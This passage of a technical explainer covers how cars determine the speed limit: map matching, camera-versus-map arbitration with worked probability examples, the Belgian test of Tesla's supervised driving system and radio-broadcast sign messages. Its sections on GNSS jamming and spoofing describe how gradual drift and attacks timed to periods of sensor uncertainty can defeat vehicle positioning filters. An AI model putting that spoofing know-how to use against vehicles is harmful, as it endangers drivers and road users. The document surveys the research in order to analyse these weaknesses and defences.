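A correct map still gives the wrong limit if the car looks up the wrong road. A car knows its position only approximately, and roads with very different limits can run side by side, split at a narrow angle or cross over one another. Map matching is the procedure for working out from position data which mapped road the car is on.

### From a position to a road

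The software starts with an estimate of the car's position, mostly from satellite signals, and collects the nearby roads as candidates. The simplest method is to pick the nearest one, but this often fails in cities, where tall buildings reflect the signals and the estimate can be off by tens of meters.

Newson and Krumm (2009), in *Hidden Markov Map Matching Through Noise and Sparseness*, describe a method that considers a whole series of positions. A hidden Markov model treats the road as something the car cannot observe directly and has to infer from noisy readings. It scores each possible route by multiplying two kinds of probability. The measurement probability expresses how well a position reading fits a road:

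p(reading | road) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the reading to the road, and σ is the typical size of the position errors, which Newson and Krumm estimated at 4.07 meters for their receiver. The transition probability expresses whether the car could have driven from one candidate road to the next:

p(road A to road B) ∝ exp(−|D_route − D_straight| / β)

D_straight is the distance between two successive readings, D_route is the driving distance between the matching points on the two roads, and β sets how much difference the model tolerates. Over a second or so, the two distances should be almost equal. If the readings are 30 meters apart but the shortest drive is a kilometer, the car has almost certainly not changed roads. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the route with the highest product without checking every combination.

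Many versions add the car's heading. *Driving with Context* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the score by (1 + cos 2Δθ) / 2, where Δθ is the angle between the car's heading and the road. This factor is zero for a street at right angles but 0.97 for a ramp that leaves at 10 degrees, so heading rules out cross streets but barely helps with ramps.

Newson and Krumm's method found exactly the right route on an 80-kilometer drive near Seattle, using one GPS reading per second. However, Newson and Krumm had produced the reference route by running the same algorithm and correcting its mistakes by hand. They also processed the trip afterward, so later readings could correct earlier matches, whereas a speed-limit display has to decide at once.

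### A motorway with a service road beside it

Suppose a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h runs 15 meters from a service road with a limit of 50 km/h. A car is on the motorway, but its position estimate is off by 10 meters toward the service road. The estimate is then only 5 meters from the service road, so the nearest-road method returns 50 km/h.

With σ at 4.07 meters, the measurement probability also favors the wrong road:

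exp((10² − 5²) / (2 × 4.07²)) = 9.6

The odds are 9.6 to 1 for the service road, and heading doesn't change them because the roads are parallel, but connectivity does. Suppose the car covers 33 meters in a second, the shortest drive to the service road is 1,000 meters longer than that, and β is 10 meters. The transition then multiplies the odds by exp(−100), and it would take 45 readings in a row, each favoring the service road by 9.6 to 1, to outweigh it.

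This protection disappears at an exit that leads to the service road. The two routes there are about equally long, and three readings with the same 10-meter error give odds of nearly 900 to 1 that the car has left the motorway. A single accurate reading would cancel all three, because the algorithm keeps both routes as candidates. But if a building or noise barrier keeps reflecting the signals, the next reading will probably be wrong too. The model doesn't account for this because it treats position errors as independent, a weakness it shares with voting across video frames.

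A larger σ makes each reading count for less. With σ at 10 meters, one such reading gives odds of 1.5 to 1 and three give about 3 to 1, so the software would take longer to detect that a car really has left the motorway.

The car's speed doesn't reliably show which road it is on. Newson and Krumm reject any route that would require more than three times the posted limit, but that is 150 km/h on the service road, so a car doing 120 km/h passes. A stricter rule would work here but suits ISA badly, because if someone drove at 100 km/h on the service road, the software would place the car on the motorway and give no warning.

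If the speed control function immediately acted on the false 50 km/h limit, it could slow the car by 32 km/h in three seconds without exceeding the EU's maximum deceleration. In the opposite error, a car on the service road gets a map limit of 120 km/h, and cruise control that follows this limit would accelerate.

### Ramps, stacked roads, tunnels and borders

Satellite positions are even less useful when one road runs above another, because both have the same horizontal position and many maps lack heights. Bi and colleagues tested several methods on public recordings from Sweden and France and on 102.6 km of driving in Shanghai, among elevated expressways with ordinary streets underneath. The table gives the share of positions that each method assigned to the right road, using satellite positions without motion sensors:

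| Method | Sweden and France | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest road | 91.4% | 64.5% |
| Hidden Markov model | 96.5% | 74.6% |
| Hidden Markov model with camera cues | 98.3% | 91.6% |

A high-precision positioning unit raised the nearest-road result in Shanghai only to 78.1 percent. The camera helped much more. One program detected objects such as bridge piers, pedestrians and traffic lights to determine whether the car was on an expressway, on an ordinary street or in a tunnel. Adding this program to the team's basic model raised the share of correct matches in Shanghai from 75.4 to 90.4 percent. Comparing lane markings with ones recorded earlier was more useful at road splits, and on its own raised that share to 83.0 percent.

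The figures overstate how often the speed limit would be wrong, because neighboring roads may have the same limit. Using camera cues to identify the road can weaken the cross-check, because fog or a dirty windshield can make the car both misread the sign and look up the wrong road.

In a tunnel, the car loses satellite signals and has to calculate its position from wheel speed and turning. A wheel-speed error of 1 percent puts the calculated position off by 30 meters after 3 kilometers, so at 100 km/h a new limit appears about a second early or late. A heading error of 1 degree moves the calculated position 17 meters sideways per kilometer. Map matching can correct this while there is only one road, but if the tunnel forks, it may place the car on the wrong branch.

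At a border, the car may also use its position to determine the country and therefore the units. A position error can then make it confuse mph with km/h, just as a forgotten country setting can. Default limits also change at borders. When a car leaves a town on an ordinary country road, the usual limit is 100 km/h in Germany and 90 km/h in Poland.

The permitted-values filter and the road-class rule may rely on the same position estimate, so a single error in that estimate can disable several cross-checks at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

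### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. In the Norwegian Public Roads Administration article *Jammertest*, Levin compares them to a 60-watt bulb at the distance of the moon. A jammer drowns out the signals with noise, so the receiver can't calculate its position. A spoofer imitates them, so the receiver calculates a false position and may give no sign that anything is wrong.

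Spoofing can happen by accident. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 conference in Portland where someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. Phones within about 10 meters locked onto its signal and displayed the wrong date or time.

Jamming can also make a car report a wrong position before it loses its position entirely. In a 2018 Norwegian test, a Skoda's navigation unit reported that the car was 318 meters underground before it stopped working. In September 2021, Norwegian authorities jammed and spoofed three vehicles over two days, using less than 1 watt. Both attacks worked on all three vehicles, and only one warned its driver that the position was missing or unreliable. Levin doesn't name the models or report what speed limits they displayed. The vehicles predate the EU's ISA requirement, so newer cars may do better.

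### What motion sensors can detect

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning, and wheel sensors measure speed. The car can use them to predict its next position and compare the prediction with the satellite position. At 50 km/h the car should move 14 meters in a second, so a jump of 100 meters in that time is clearly false. The satellite position is also clearly false if it stays still while the wheels are rotating, or veers left while the car turns right.

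Slow changes are much harder to detect. If the false position drifts sideways at 0.3 meters per second, it crosses the 15-meter gap between the motorway and the service road in 50 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car's apparent direction would be wrong by only half a degree, which could easily pass for sensor error. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this kind of gradual mismatch and notes that systems combining several sensors may still accept false signals that fit the vehicle's motion.

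*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) adds the front camera, comparing the maneuver that the camera and motion sensors indicate with the one that the satellite positions imply. The team tested the system with false wrong turns, frozen positions and slow drift while the car was stationary. To save computing power, the system runs the comparison only when speed, turning or acceleration suggests a change of maneuver, so on a straight motorway it might not check at all while the satellite position drifted toward the service road.

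Street layouts can also help an attacker. Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir found in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* that regular city grids contain many routes with the same pattern of turns. A false route can therefore match the motion sensor readings even though the car is somewhere else.

### Spoofed navigation and spoofed sensor fusion

In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) examined whether false positions could lead a driver to the wrong destination without arousing suspicion. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed the navigation to the wrong places. Across 600 taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, the team found an average of 1,547 possible false routes per trip. For 99.8 percent of the trips, at least one false route included a stretch against the traffic. The team confirmed in a road test with their own car that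 the false instructions could appear in real time.

The attack depends on false routes that resemble the real roads, so the instructions make sense to the driver. A car's map matching would also struggle to tell the false route from the real one, and would return the speed limits of the streets on the false route. But Zeng and colleagues measured the range and reliability of their transmitter with a phone, and a built-in system that also uses wheel speed may be harder to deceive.

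Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested a stronger design, the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. It combines satellite positions with inertial sensors and lidar, which measures the surroundings with lasers. A Kalman filter predicts the car's position and then corrects it with each measurement. In one dimension, the correction is

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

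P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R that of the measurement, both as variances. With P = 1 and R = 4 square meters, K is 0.2, so the filter moves a fifth of the way toward the measurement. A separate test rejects outliers, for which

(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841

In this example, the test rejects any difference above 4.4 meters. If the car's position estimate becomes less certain and P rises to 16, K increases to 0.8 and the test accepts differences of up to 8.8 meters. The filter therefore accepts larger errors and gives them more weight when the position estimate is less certain.

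Sensor fusion limited the effect of spoofing. Even with the most effective spoofing the team could find, 71 percent of attempts moved the calculated position by less than 50 centimeters. An attack needed to move it more than 90 centimeters to take a car off the road and 2.4 meters to put it in the opposite lane. But during periods of high uncertainty, the false signals could dominate the filter, which then rejected correct readings from other sensors as outliers. An attack that waited for such periods succeeded within two minutes in at least 97 percent of off-road attempts and 91.3 percent of wrong-way attempts on each of six recorded drives. These figures assume the best attack settings for each drive. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rates were 84.2 percent for off-road attacks and 80.7 percent for wrong-way attacks.

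The team replayed recorded sensor data, so the results do not show how often the attack would work on a moving car. However, they show that adding sensors does not always prevent a false position. Placing a car on a service road 15 meters away requires a larger shift, of at least 7.5 meters if the software picks the nearest road, but most ordinary cars have no lidar to reveal the error.

Later work has not settled how likely such attacks are. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a standard classification of attacks that rates gradual spoofing as potentially serious but highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it requires.

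### Interference around the Baltic

Drivers near the Baltic are more likely to encounter interference that isn't aimed at them. The European Commission (2025) wrote that a growing number of users experienced position errors of hundreds of kilometers every day, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. An error that large could place a car in the wrong country on its map.

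Interia Biznes' *Zła pozycja hulajnogi czy dostawcy jedzenia* (2026) reports that interference lasted 90 hours in Pomerania, northern Poland, in July 2026. That September, a journalist described the effect on a drive from Pomerania to Warsaw in Auto Świat's *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści*. The map in CarPlay, which shows phone apps on the car's screen, sometimes placed the car beside the road or in a field. InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026) reports heavy interference around Stockholm, Helsinki and Tallinn from 21 to 23 November, but it discusses aircraft and ships, not cars.

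None of these reports mentions a wrong speed limit. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a driver can see that the car is not in a field but would probably blame the map for a wrong limit. The journalist's account also concerns a phone app, and the car's own system may have had a more accurate position.

Finnish figures suggest that interference is a much smaller problem on the ground than in the air. The transport agency Traficom received only five reports of ground-level interference in 2024. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (Traficom, 2026) describes a clear rise in observations since February 2026, including some spoofing, but attributes part of the rise to better monitoring. Some interference comes from other road users. Traficom (2023) had detected 379 illegal jammers in 2023 by 9 June. People typically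 use them in cars to hide the location of a vehicle, a phone or a tachograph, the device that records a truck driver's hours.

### Authenticated satellite signals

Galileo now offers some protection against spoofing. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) adds a digital signature to the data that each satellite broadcasts, including its orbit and clock data. A receiver can use the signature to check that the data came from Galileo and that nobody altered them. The service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

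A receiver calculates its position from both the content and the arrival times of the signals. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay, a technique called meaconing, leaves the signature intact but changes the apparent distance to the satellites. The planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to address this by authenticating the distance measurement on another Galileo signal. *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also announces plans to authenticate GPS navigation data.

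Levin writes that ISA must use at least Galileo for positioning, but a car benefits from Galileo's signature only if its receiver checks it. *From Testing to Operations*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, reports that compatible receivers are already available. A receiver that also accepts unsigned signals needs a rule for what to do when they disagree with the signed ones. Authentication cannot restore a jammed signal, so the car still needs its wheel and motion sensors. Authentication also cannot determine which of two parallel roads the car is on.

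## Deciding between the camera and the map

A car's camera may read 80 on a sign where the map lists 50, even when the car has correctly identified the road it is on. Arbitration is the procedure for choosing which source to use. The choice matters most when one source is wrong, and the car usually cannot directly check which one.

### Five policies

The simplest policies give one source priority. If the camera has priority, the car uses its reading wherever there is one and the map limit everywhere else. This works well at roadworks, where the sign is newer than the map, but a strip of tape on a sign can change the limit the car uses. If the map has priority, the camera only fills gaps in the map. Tape then has no effect on a mapped road, but the car also ignores genuine new signs there, and a car that never displays a limit missing from the map fails the EU approval test.

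The car can also use the lower of the camera and map limits. An altered sign then can't raise the perceived limit above the map limit, but a false 5 km/h sign can still lower it. If the authorities have raised a limit from 60 to 100 km/h and the map still has 60, the car stays at 60 even when the new sign is legible.

A car can estimate how reliable the camera and the map each are at that moment and pick the more probable limit. It can also show that the limit is uncertain by putting a question mark next to the number. Cruise control then waits for the driver to confirm any increase.

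The table compares the policies for a car that uses the map limit if it has read no sign since the last place where the map limit changed. The map is right in every case except the last, where the sign is right.

| Policy | Reading too high | Reading too low | Hidden sign | Invented sign | Stale map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign prevails | Too high | Too low | Correct | False limit | Correct |
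| Map prevails | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Lower value prevails | Correct | Too low | Correct | Too low, or correct if the false limit is higher | Too low, or correct if the real limit has fallen |
| Weighted evidence | Usually too high | Usually too low | Correct | Depends on the camera's confidence | Usually correct |
| Display of doubt | Question mark | Question mark | Correct | Question mark | Question mark |

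The policies do well in the hidden-sign column only because the map is right. If someone hides the sign at unmapped roadworks, every policy leaves the car at the old limit without indicating any uncertainty.

Showing drivers a question mark also becomes less useful as more of the map goes out of date. If several percent of the map's limits are outdated, drivers will see many question marks beside correct readings, and some will probably start confirming the number without looking.

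A manufacturer can also combine policies. For example, the display can show the limit read from the sign, while cruise control uses the lower of the camera and map values. This combination still meets the legal requirement for new signs.

### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose the map says 50 km/h and the camera reads 80. A car that weighs the evidence needs an estimate of how often each source fails. These figures are invented:

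- The map is right with probability 0.95.
- If the limit has changed, the new limit is 80 with probability 0.2.
- The camera reads 80 from a real 50 sign with probability 0.002.
- The camera reads 80 from a real 80 sign with probability 0.98.

Either the map is right and the camera has misread the sign, or the limit has changed to 80 and the camera is right:

map right: 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0019

camera right: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.0098

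Bayes' rule compares each result with the total:

P(camera right) = 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0019) = 0.84

This ignores the very small chance that the limit has changed to a third value and the camera has misread that too.

When the camera and the map differ in this way, the camera's reading is more likely to be correct, even though the map is right 95 percent of the time. The two sources usually agree, and a changed limit is about five times as likely as a misread sign to explain this kind of disagreement.

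Tampering adds to the chance that the camera reads 80 from a real 50 sign. If someone has altered a share t of the 50 signs so that they read as 80, the two explanations are equally likely when

0.95 × (0.002 + t) = 0.0098

This gives t = 0.0083, or about 1 sign in 120. The true share is almost certainly far smaller. At 1 in 100,000, the camera would still be right 84 percent of the time, so a car tuned to minimize ordinary errors would accept 80. It would also accept 80 at the one sign that someone had altered, because the calculation does not distinguish that sign from the others.

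The result depends heavily on the quality of the map:

| Chance that the map is right | Chance that the camera is right when they disagree | Share of altered signs at which the map becomes the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 92% | 1 in 50 |
| 0.95 | 84% | 1 in 120 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 1 in 500 |
| 0.99 | 50% | None needed |

A better map therefore also protects against tampering, provided the software knows, for example from confidence labels, that the map is better.

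The estimated misreading rate matters as much. The lowest estimate from Groß and colleagues' uncertainty wrapper, the model that estimates how likely a sign reading is to be wrong, was 0.72 percent. Using that rate instead of 0.2 percent reduces the camera's chance of being right from 84 to 59 percent. This calculation is pessimistic because the wrapper's estimate covers all wrong readings, not only those that mistake a 50 for an 80.

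The most probable limit is not always the safest choice. Driving at 80 where the limit is 50 is more dangerous than driving at 50 where the limit is 80. If C_high is the harm from the first error and C_low the harm from the second, cruise control should adopt 80 only when

P(80) × C_low > P(50) × C_high

With the original figures, a limit of 80 is 5.2 times as likely as 50. If wrongly choosing 80 is more than 5.2 times as harmful as wrongly choosing 50, the car should stay at 50 even though 80 is probably correct.

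Waiting for a second sign also helps. If the next sign reads 80 as well, and the two readings are independent, the odds rise from about 5 to 1 to about 2,500 to 1. An attacker would then have to alter two signs. But the car adopts a genuine new limit one sign late, so this rule suits only increases.

### Belief masses and conflict

Bayes' rule needs a probability for every possibility, including how likely it is that an outdated limit of 50 on the map has become 80. Dempster-Shafer theory, or belief theory, allows part of the belief based on a source to remain uncommitted. In *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011) preferred it to the Bayesian approach because it handles both ignorance and conflicting sources well. Their work followed a prototype that Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues described in *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and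 static GPS cartography* (2010). That paper suggested that the result could either inform the driver or set the maximum speed of cruise control.

Puthon and colleagues' system chooses from a set D of 15 French speed limits between 5 and 130 km/h. Each source divides a total belief of 1 among single limits or groups of limits, and each share is called a belief mass. Mass on the whole set D represents ignorance.

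The camera's mass for a limit comes from the neural network that reads the digits, and it grows with the number of successive frames in which the software recognizes the sign. As with voting, a sticker that fools the network in every frame would increase the support for the false limit.

The map's belief depends on five properties of the place: the type of road, whether it is in a built-up area, whether there is a junction, whether it is a highway exit, and whether the map stores a limit there. The software then multiplies this belief by a reliability r between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to D:

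m'(A) = r × m(A) for a limit A

m'(D) = r × m(D) + (1 − r)

Four criteria determine r: confidence in the car's position, the quality of the digitized road, the road's class, and whether route guidance is on. The three researchers had proposed this discount in 2010 in *Improvement of multisensor fusion in speed limit determination by quantifying navigation reliability* and called their preliminary results promising.

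To combine the sources, the software multiplies every mass from the camera by every mass from the map. Each product goes to the limits that the two have in common. If they have none, the product goes into the conflict K. The final masses are

m(A) = Σ m_camera(B) × m_map(C) / (1 − K), for all pairs where B and C overlap in exactly A

In an invented example, the camera assigns a mass of 0.9 to 80 km/h and 0.1 to D. The map assigns all its mass to 50 km/h before the discount, and with r = 0.8 this becomes 0.8 for 50 and 0.2 for D. The conflict is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The mass for 80 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the mass for 50 is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing both by 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 gives 0.64 for 80 and 0.29 for 50, so the car chooses 80.

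| Map reliability r | Conflict K | Belief in 80 (camera) | Belief in 50 (map) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

When each source supports a single limit, the rule selects the limit from the source with the larger mass. The camera's mass is 0.9, so the map's limit is used once its mass, r, exceeds 0.9. The outcome depends on how the engineers set the masses, and Puthon and colleagues chose the weights of the criteria empirically. Poor satellite reception lowers r, which is sensible because the car may be looking up the wrong road. However, jamming the satellite signals could therefore make the system more likely to accept an altered sign.

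Dividing by 1 − K can produce strange results when the sources conflict strongly. Suppose the camera assigns a belief of 0.99 to 80 and 0.01 to 60, while the map assigns 0.99 to 50 and 0.01 to 60. The rule then gives 60 a belief of 1 because it is the only limit they share, even though each source gave it only 0.01. Leaving some belief uncommitted largely prevents this. If each source first moves a tenth of its belief to D, the combined belief in 60 falls to 0.01, and 50 and 80 get 0.47 each.

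*Fusing navigation and vision information with the Transferable Belief Model*, a later design by Daniel and Lauffenburger, constructs the belief masses so that any conflict left after the fusion comes only from disagreement between the camera and the map. A special decision rule then takes that conflict into account. A manufacturer could similarly use a high K as the signal to display a question mark or make cruise control wait. In the example with r = 0.8, the car would then not simply display 80, because 72 percent of the combined belief was contradictory.

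### Results on French roads

Puthon and colleagues tested their system on four drives with a total length of 264 km. The table shows the share of the distance over which each version had the right limit:

| Drive | Map alone | First fusion | Camera alone, improved | Fusion with improved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 64.7 km | 81% | 67% | 48% | 86% |
| Mostly urban, 20.3 km | 98% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
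| Mostly highway, 124.1 km | 69% | 60% | 45% | 74% |
| No highway, 54.9 km | 65% | 56% | 69% | 84% |

The first fusion was worse than the map alone on every drive, by 8 to 14 percentage points, partly because the camera read genuine signs that did not apply to the car, such as a lower limit for a highway exit. The improved version also looked for arrows on the plates below signs and tracked lane markings to ignore signs for exits the car had not taken. The map alone was right for 73 percent of the distance driven, the first fusion for 63 percent and the improved version for 81 percent.

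These results show that a second source can make the perceived limit less accurate if the software overestimates how well that source fits the situation. The paper's headline gain of 19 percent appears to come from the last drive alone, since the gain was 5 points on two other drives and zero on the urban drive.

The result from repeating the last drive under a cloudy sky is hard to explain. The map alone was right over 27 percent of the distance and the camera alone over 17 percent, yet the fusion was right over 87 percent. If the fused limit always matched one of the sources, it could have been right over at most 44 percent. The fusion can produce a limit that neither source gave, and the system also stores previous limits, but Puthon and colleagues do not explain why these effects would be so large or why clouds would affect the map's accuracy. None of the drives included an altered sign,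 so the results provide no evidence about tampering.

### What manufacturers disclose

Patents describe similar designs. Bahlmann, Baratoff and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-modal speed limit assistant*, a Siemens patent, combine a camera-based and a map-based system in a probabilistic fusion unit. Basset, Bradai and colleagues (2013), in *Process for the automatic determination of speed limitations on a road*, attach a confidence index to each limit that the map data suggest. Patents show what a company wanted to protect, though, so they are weak evidence of what its cars do.

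Owner's manuals state which sources a car uses, but often not which one takes priority. The Volvo Cars manual, for example, lists damaged signs and incorrect map data among the causes of errors but does not say whether the camera or the map prevails. Incorrect map data could cause errors by overruling the camera, or only by filling in where there is no sign.

Tesla's approach has changed since the early Model S, which compared detected signs with GPS data. TomTom's *Whitepaper ADAS Map Speed Limits* lists the Model 3 and Model X as purely map-based in Euro NCAP's 2019 tests, where they averaged 2.9 out of 3 points for speed-limit information. Camera-based systems averaged 2.4, and a system that combined both sources scored 3. However, TomTom sells maps, and two models from one manufacturer are a small sample. According to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026), Tesla's supervised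 self-driving system now uses both cameras and map data. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* says the European version displays a question mark when the limit is uncertain.

The rest has to be inferred from how cars behave, and most incidents fit several policies. The Volkswagen that braked for a long-removed 60 km/h limit was probably following an old map, but a car that gives signs priority over the map would have done the same, because there was no sign to contradict the map. McAfee's Tesla may have given the camera priority, or it may have had no stored limit. To identify the policy, a tester would need to know the limit in the car's map and show the car signs with limits above and below it.

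### The Johanna.be test in Belgium

A Belgian test in July 2026 recorded what looks like a failure of arbitration between the camera and the map. Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla with FSD (Supervised), the carmaker's supervised self-driving system, for about 400 km over three days. The test focused on 30 km/h zones, residential zones with a 20 km/h limit, and cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists.

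johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55 percent of the 30 km/h segments tested in the Brussels region. In those segments, its average speed was 44 km/h. It also exceeded the limit in 42 percent of the cases examined in residential zones.

In the great majority of the 30 km/h zones, the display gave the driver the wrong limit. According to Claims Journal, the screen often showed a limit of 50 even when it also showed that the system had recognized a 30 km/h sign. In these cases the camera had read the sign correctly and the error arose afterwards, whereas in McAfee's test the camera misread the sign.

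Nobody has established the cause. An outdated map limit may have overruled the camera. Brussels made 30 km/h its default limit in January 2021, so older map data would still have 50 for many streets, but that data would have been more than five years out of date. Alternatively, the software may have mishandled zones. In Belgium, an ordinary speed-limit sign applies only up to the next junction, whereas a zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone. A car that confused the two would return to 50 after the first junction, even if its camera had read the signs correctly. A display fault could also produce the same reading.

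If this model passed the EU's test with unmapped signs, it is less likely to follow a rule that always favors the map. But a car could pass that test by displaying 30 briefly and then returning to 50, although the error would count against it on the longer reliability drive.

Johanna.be is a campaign group that chose streets where errors matter most to the people it represents, so its percentages do not describe Belgian roads as a whole. Other tests also found problems with speed limits. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a Dutch test drive in which a Tesla often traveled at the wrong speed. In a 100-day trial of Tesla's system, the University of Queensland (2026) found that it had trouble with time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones. Neither account separates the camera reading from the map limit, so the Belgian observation remains the most useful for studying how a car chooses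 between them.

### Tesla, the regulators and the EU vote

The wrong limit may not explain all of the speeding, because the software can exceed limits by design. One of the exemptions from EU rules that Tesla has requested, listed on its *Article 39* page, would let the car exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match the surrounding traffic. The Finnish regulator Traficom notes that this kind of speed control departs from current legislation. A car doing 44 km/h in a 30 zone might have been following the false 50 km/h limit, the surrounding traffic, or both.

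Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions about the Belgian test. Earlier in September, it had published a study that found cars using the system did not speed excessively and matched the surrounding traffic. But a car can match the traffic and still show the driver the wrong limit, so the study does not address the finding about the display.

The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, called it "a learning system" and stressed that the driver remains fully responsible. That is a heavy burden, because a driver who misses the 30 sign and checks the screen sees a 50. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved the system in Europe, said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring.

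Both authorities relied on testing before they approved the system. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions more than 1,000 of its own test runs and data from vehicles driven in Europe. Belgium added a 5,000 km test, carried out with a single car according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues*. EVwire lists cycle streets, supplementary signs and the detection of built-up areas among the situations the Belgian test was designed to cover.

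The political dispute has mainly been about the speed offset. In April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the offset. According to GoAuto, Estonian and Danish officials responded to such concerns by saying that the driver is responsible for obeying the limit.

Member states did not vote at their meeting on 6 October. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, reported beforehand that the agenda allowed only 25 minutes for further discussion. On the same day, Germany's transport ministry announced that it would support a margin of up to 10 percent above the limit. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that the version approved in the Netherlands had allowed up to 50 percent above the detected limit. Tesla also renamed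 the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because the ministry considered the old name misleading.

*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the 10 percent cap in early November. The European Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December. EU approval needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

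The cap does not correct the error that Johanna.be observed, since a car that registers a 50 km/h limit in a 30 km/h zone may still drive at 55 km/h. The average speed in the Belgian segments was 44 km/h, already below the false limit of 50, so the new cap would not have reduced it.

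## Sign information sent to the car by radio

On some European roads, the operator transmits the speed limit shown on a sign by radio. This third source can help resolve a conflict when a car's camera reads 80 and its map has 50. The car can receive the limit in fog or behind a truck, tape on the sign doesn't change it, and the operator can update it far faster than a map can be updated.

### What the message contains

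Europe uses the in-vehicle information message (IVIM) to send sign information to cars by radio. ISO/TS 19321, now in its third edition, specifies the message's data structure (ISO, 2024). An older standard requires in-vehicle sign information to be consistent with what a road sign would display (ISO, 2016). The message therefore repeats the sign and does not set its own limit.

Mobilidata's *IVIM*, documentation from a Flemish traffic-data program, includes a complete decoded message:

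| Part of the message | Flemish example |
|---|---|
| Sign and value | Speed limit, 30 km/h |
| Lane | Lane 1 |
| Place | A reference point and 14 points that trace the zone |
| Heading | 207.5 degrees, roughly south-southwest |
| Validity | Ten minutes |
| Status | New (later messages can update or cancel it) |

A message can also restrict the limit to certain types of vehicle. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Automotive Requirements for the Infrastructure to Vehicle Information (IVI) Service* (2023), a specification from carmakers and their suppliers, describes a relevance zone and a detection zone for motorways. The relevance zone is the stretch where the limit applies, and it normally starts within 3 meters of the sign. The detection zone is the 800 to 2,000 meter approach to the relevance zone, where the car should already have the information.

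A roadside unit can broadcast sign information to the car by short-range radio, repeating the message every half second. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* gives the range of its radio system as up to 800 meters. A car at 120 km/h covers that distance in 24 seconds, so it could receive 48 copies before it reaches the transmitter. In a Finnish trial on 1.7 km of road, 90 to 98 percent of safety messages arrived, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025). At that rate, a car would almost certainly receive at least one copy unless a hill or a jammer blocked the signal for the whole approach.

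The other way to send sign information to the car is over the mobile network. Operators can publish the broadcast message on a server with the same identification number and security data (Böhm, 2025, *9 years of C-ITS operations in Europe*). A car that receives both copies can recognize them as one message and should not count them as two independent confirmations.

The American counterpart is the Traveler Information Message, part of the SAE J2735 message set. It also combines a place, a direction, a start time and a duration with content such as a speed limit, which it can describe using a list of American codes called ITIS. The European structure has a field for these codes too, but the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium notes that C-Roads, the platform on which European countries coordinate their specifications, forbids using that field. A carmaker that sells on both continents therefore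 needs software for both formats.

### Finding the right lane

Limits can differ between lanes, so the message lists the lanes to which a sign applies and can give the total number of lanes. The car still has to know which lane it is in, and satellite positioning alone is rarely accurate enough. Newson and Krumm estimated a typical error of 4.07 meters for their receiver. With that error, a car in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane would get a position inside that lane only about a third of the time. A camera that counts lane markings can do better, but the check then has the same weaknesses as the sign reading, which also relies on a camera.

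The operator's data also have limited accuracy. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium allows the points that describe a zone to be up to 3 meters from the center of the lanes, nearly a full lane width, or 1 meter where the data must support automated driving. C-Roads also requires a heading for each zone, but the consortium doubts that this would always separate a motorway from an exit ramp, because the two initially run in the same direction, which is also a problem for map matching.

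### What a signature proves

Anyone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast a false limit, so operators sign their messages. The roadside unit calculates a short digest of the message and uses a private key to sign the digest. The car checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a 50 to an 80 on the way, the check fails. The signed data also include the time of signing, so the car can reject an old message that an attacker replays.

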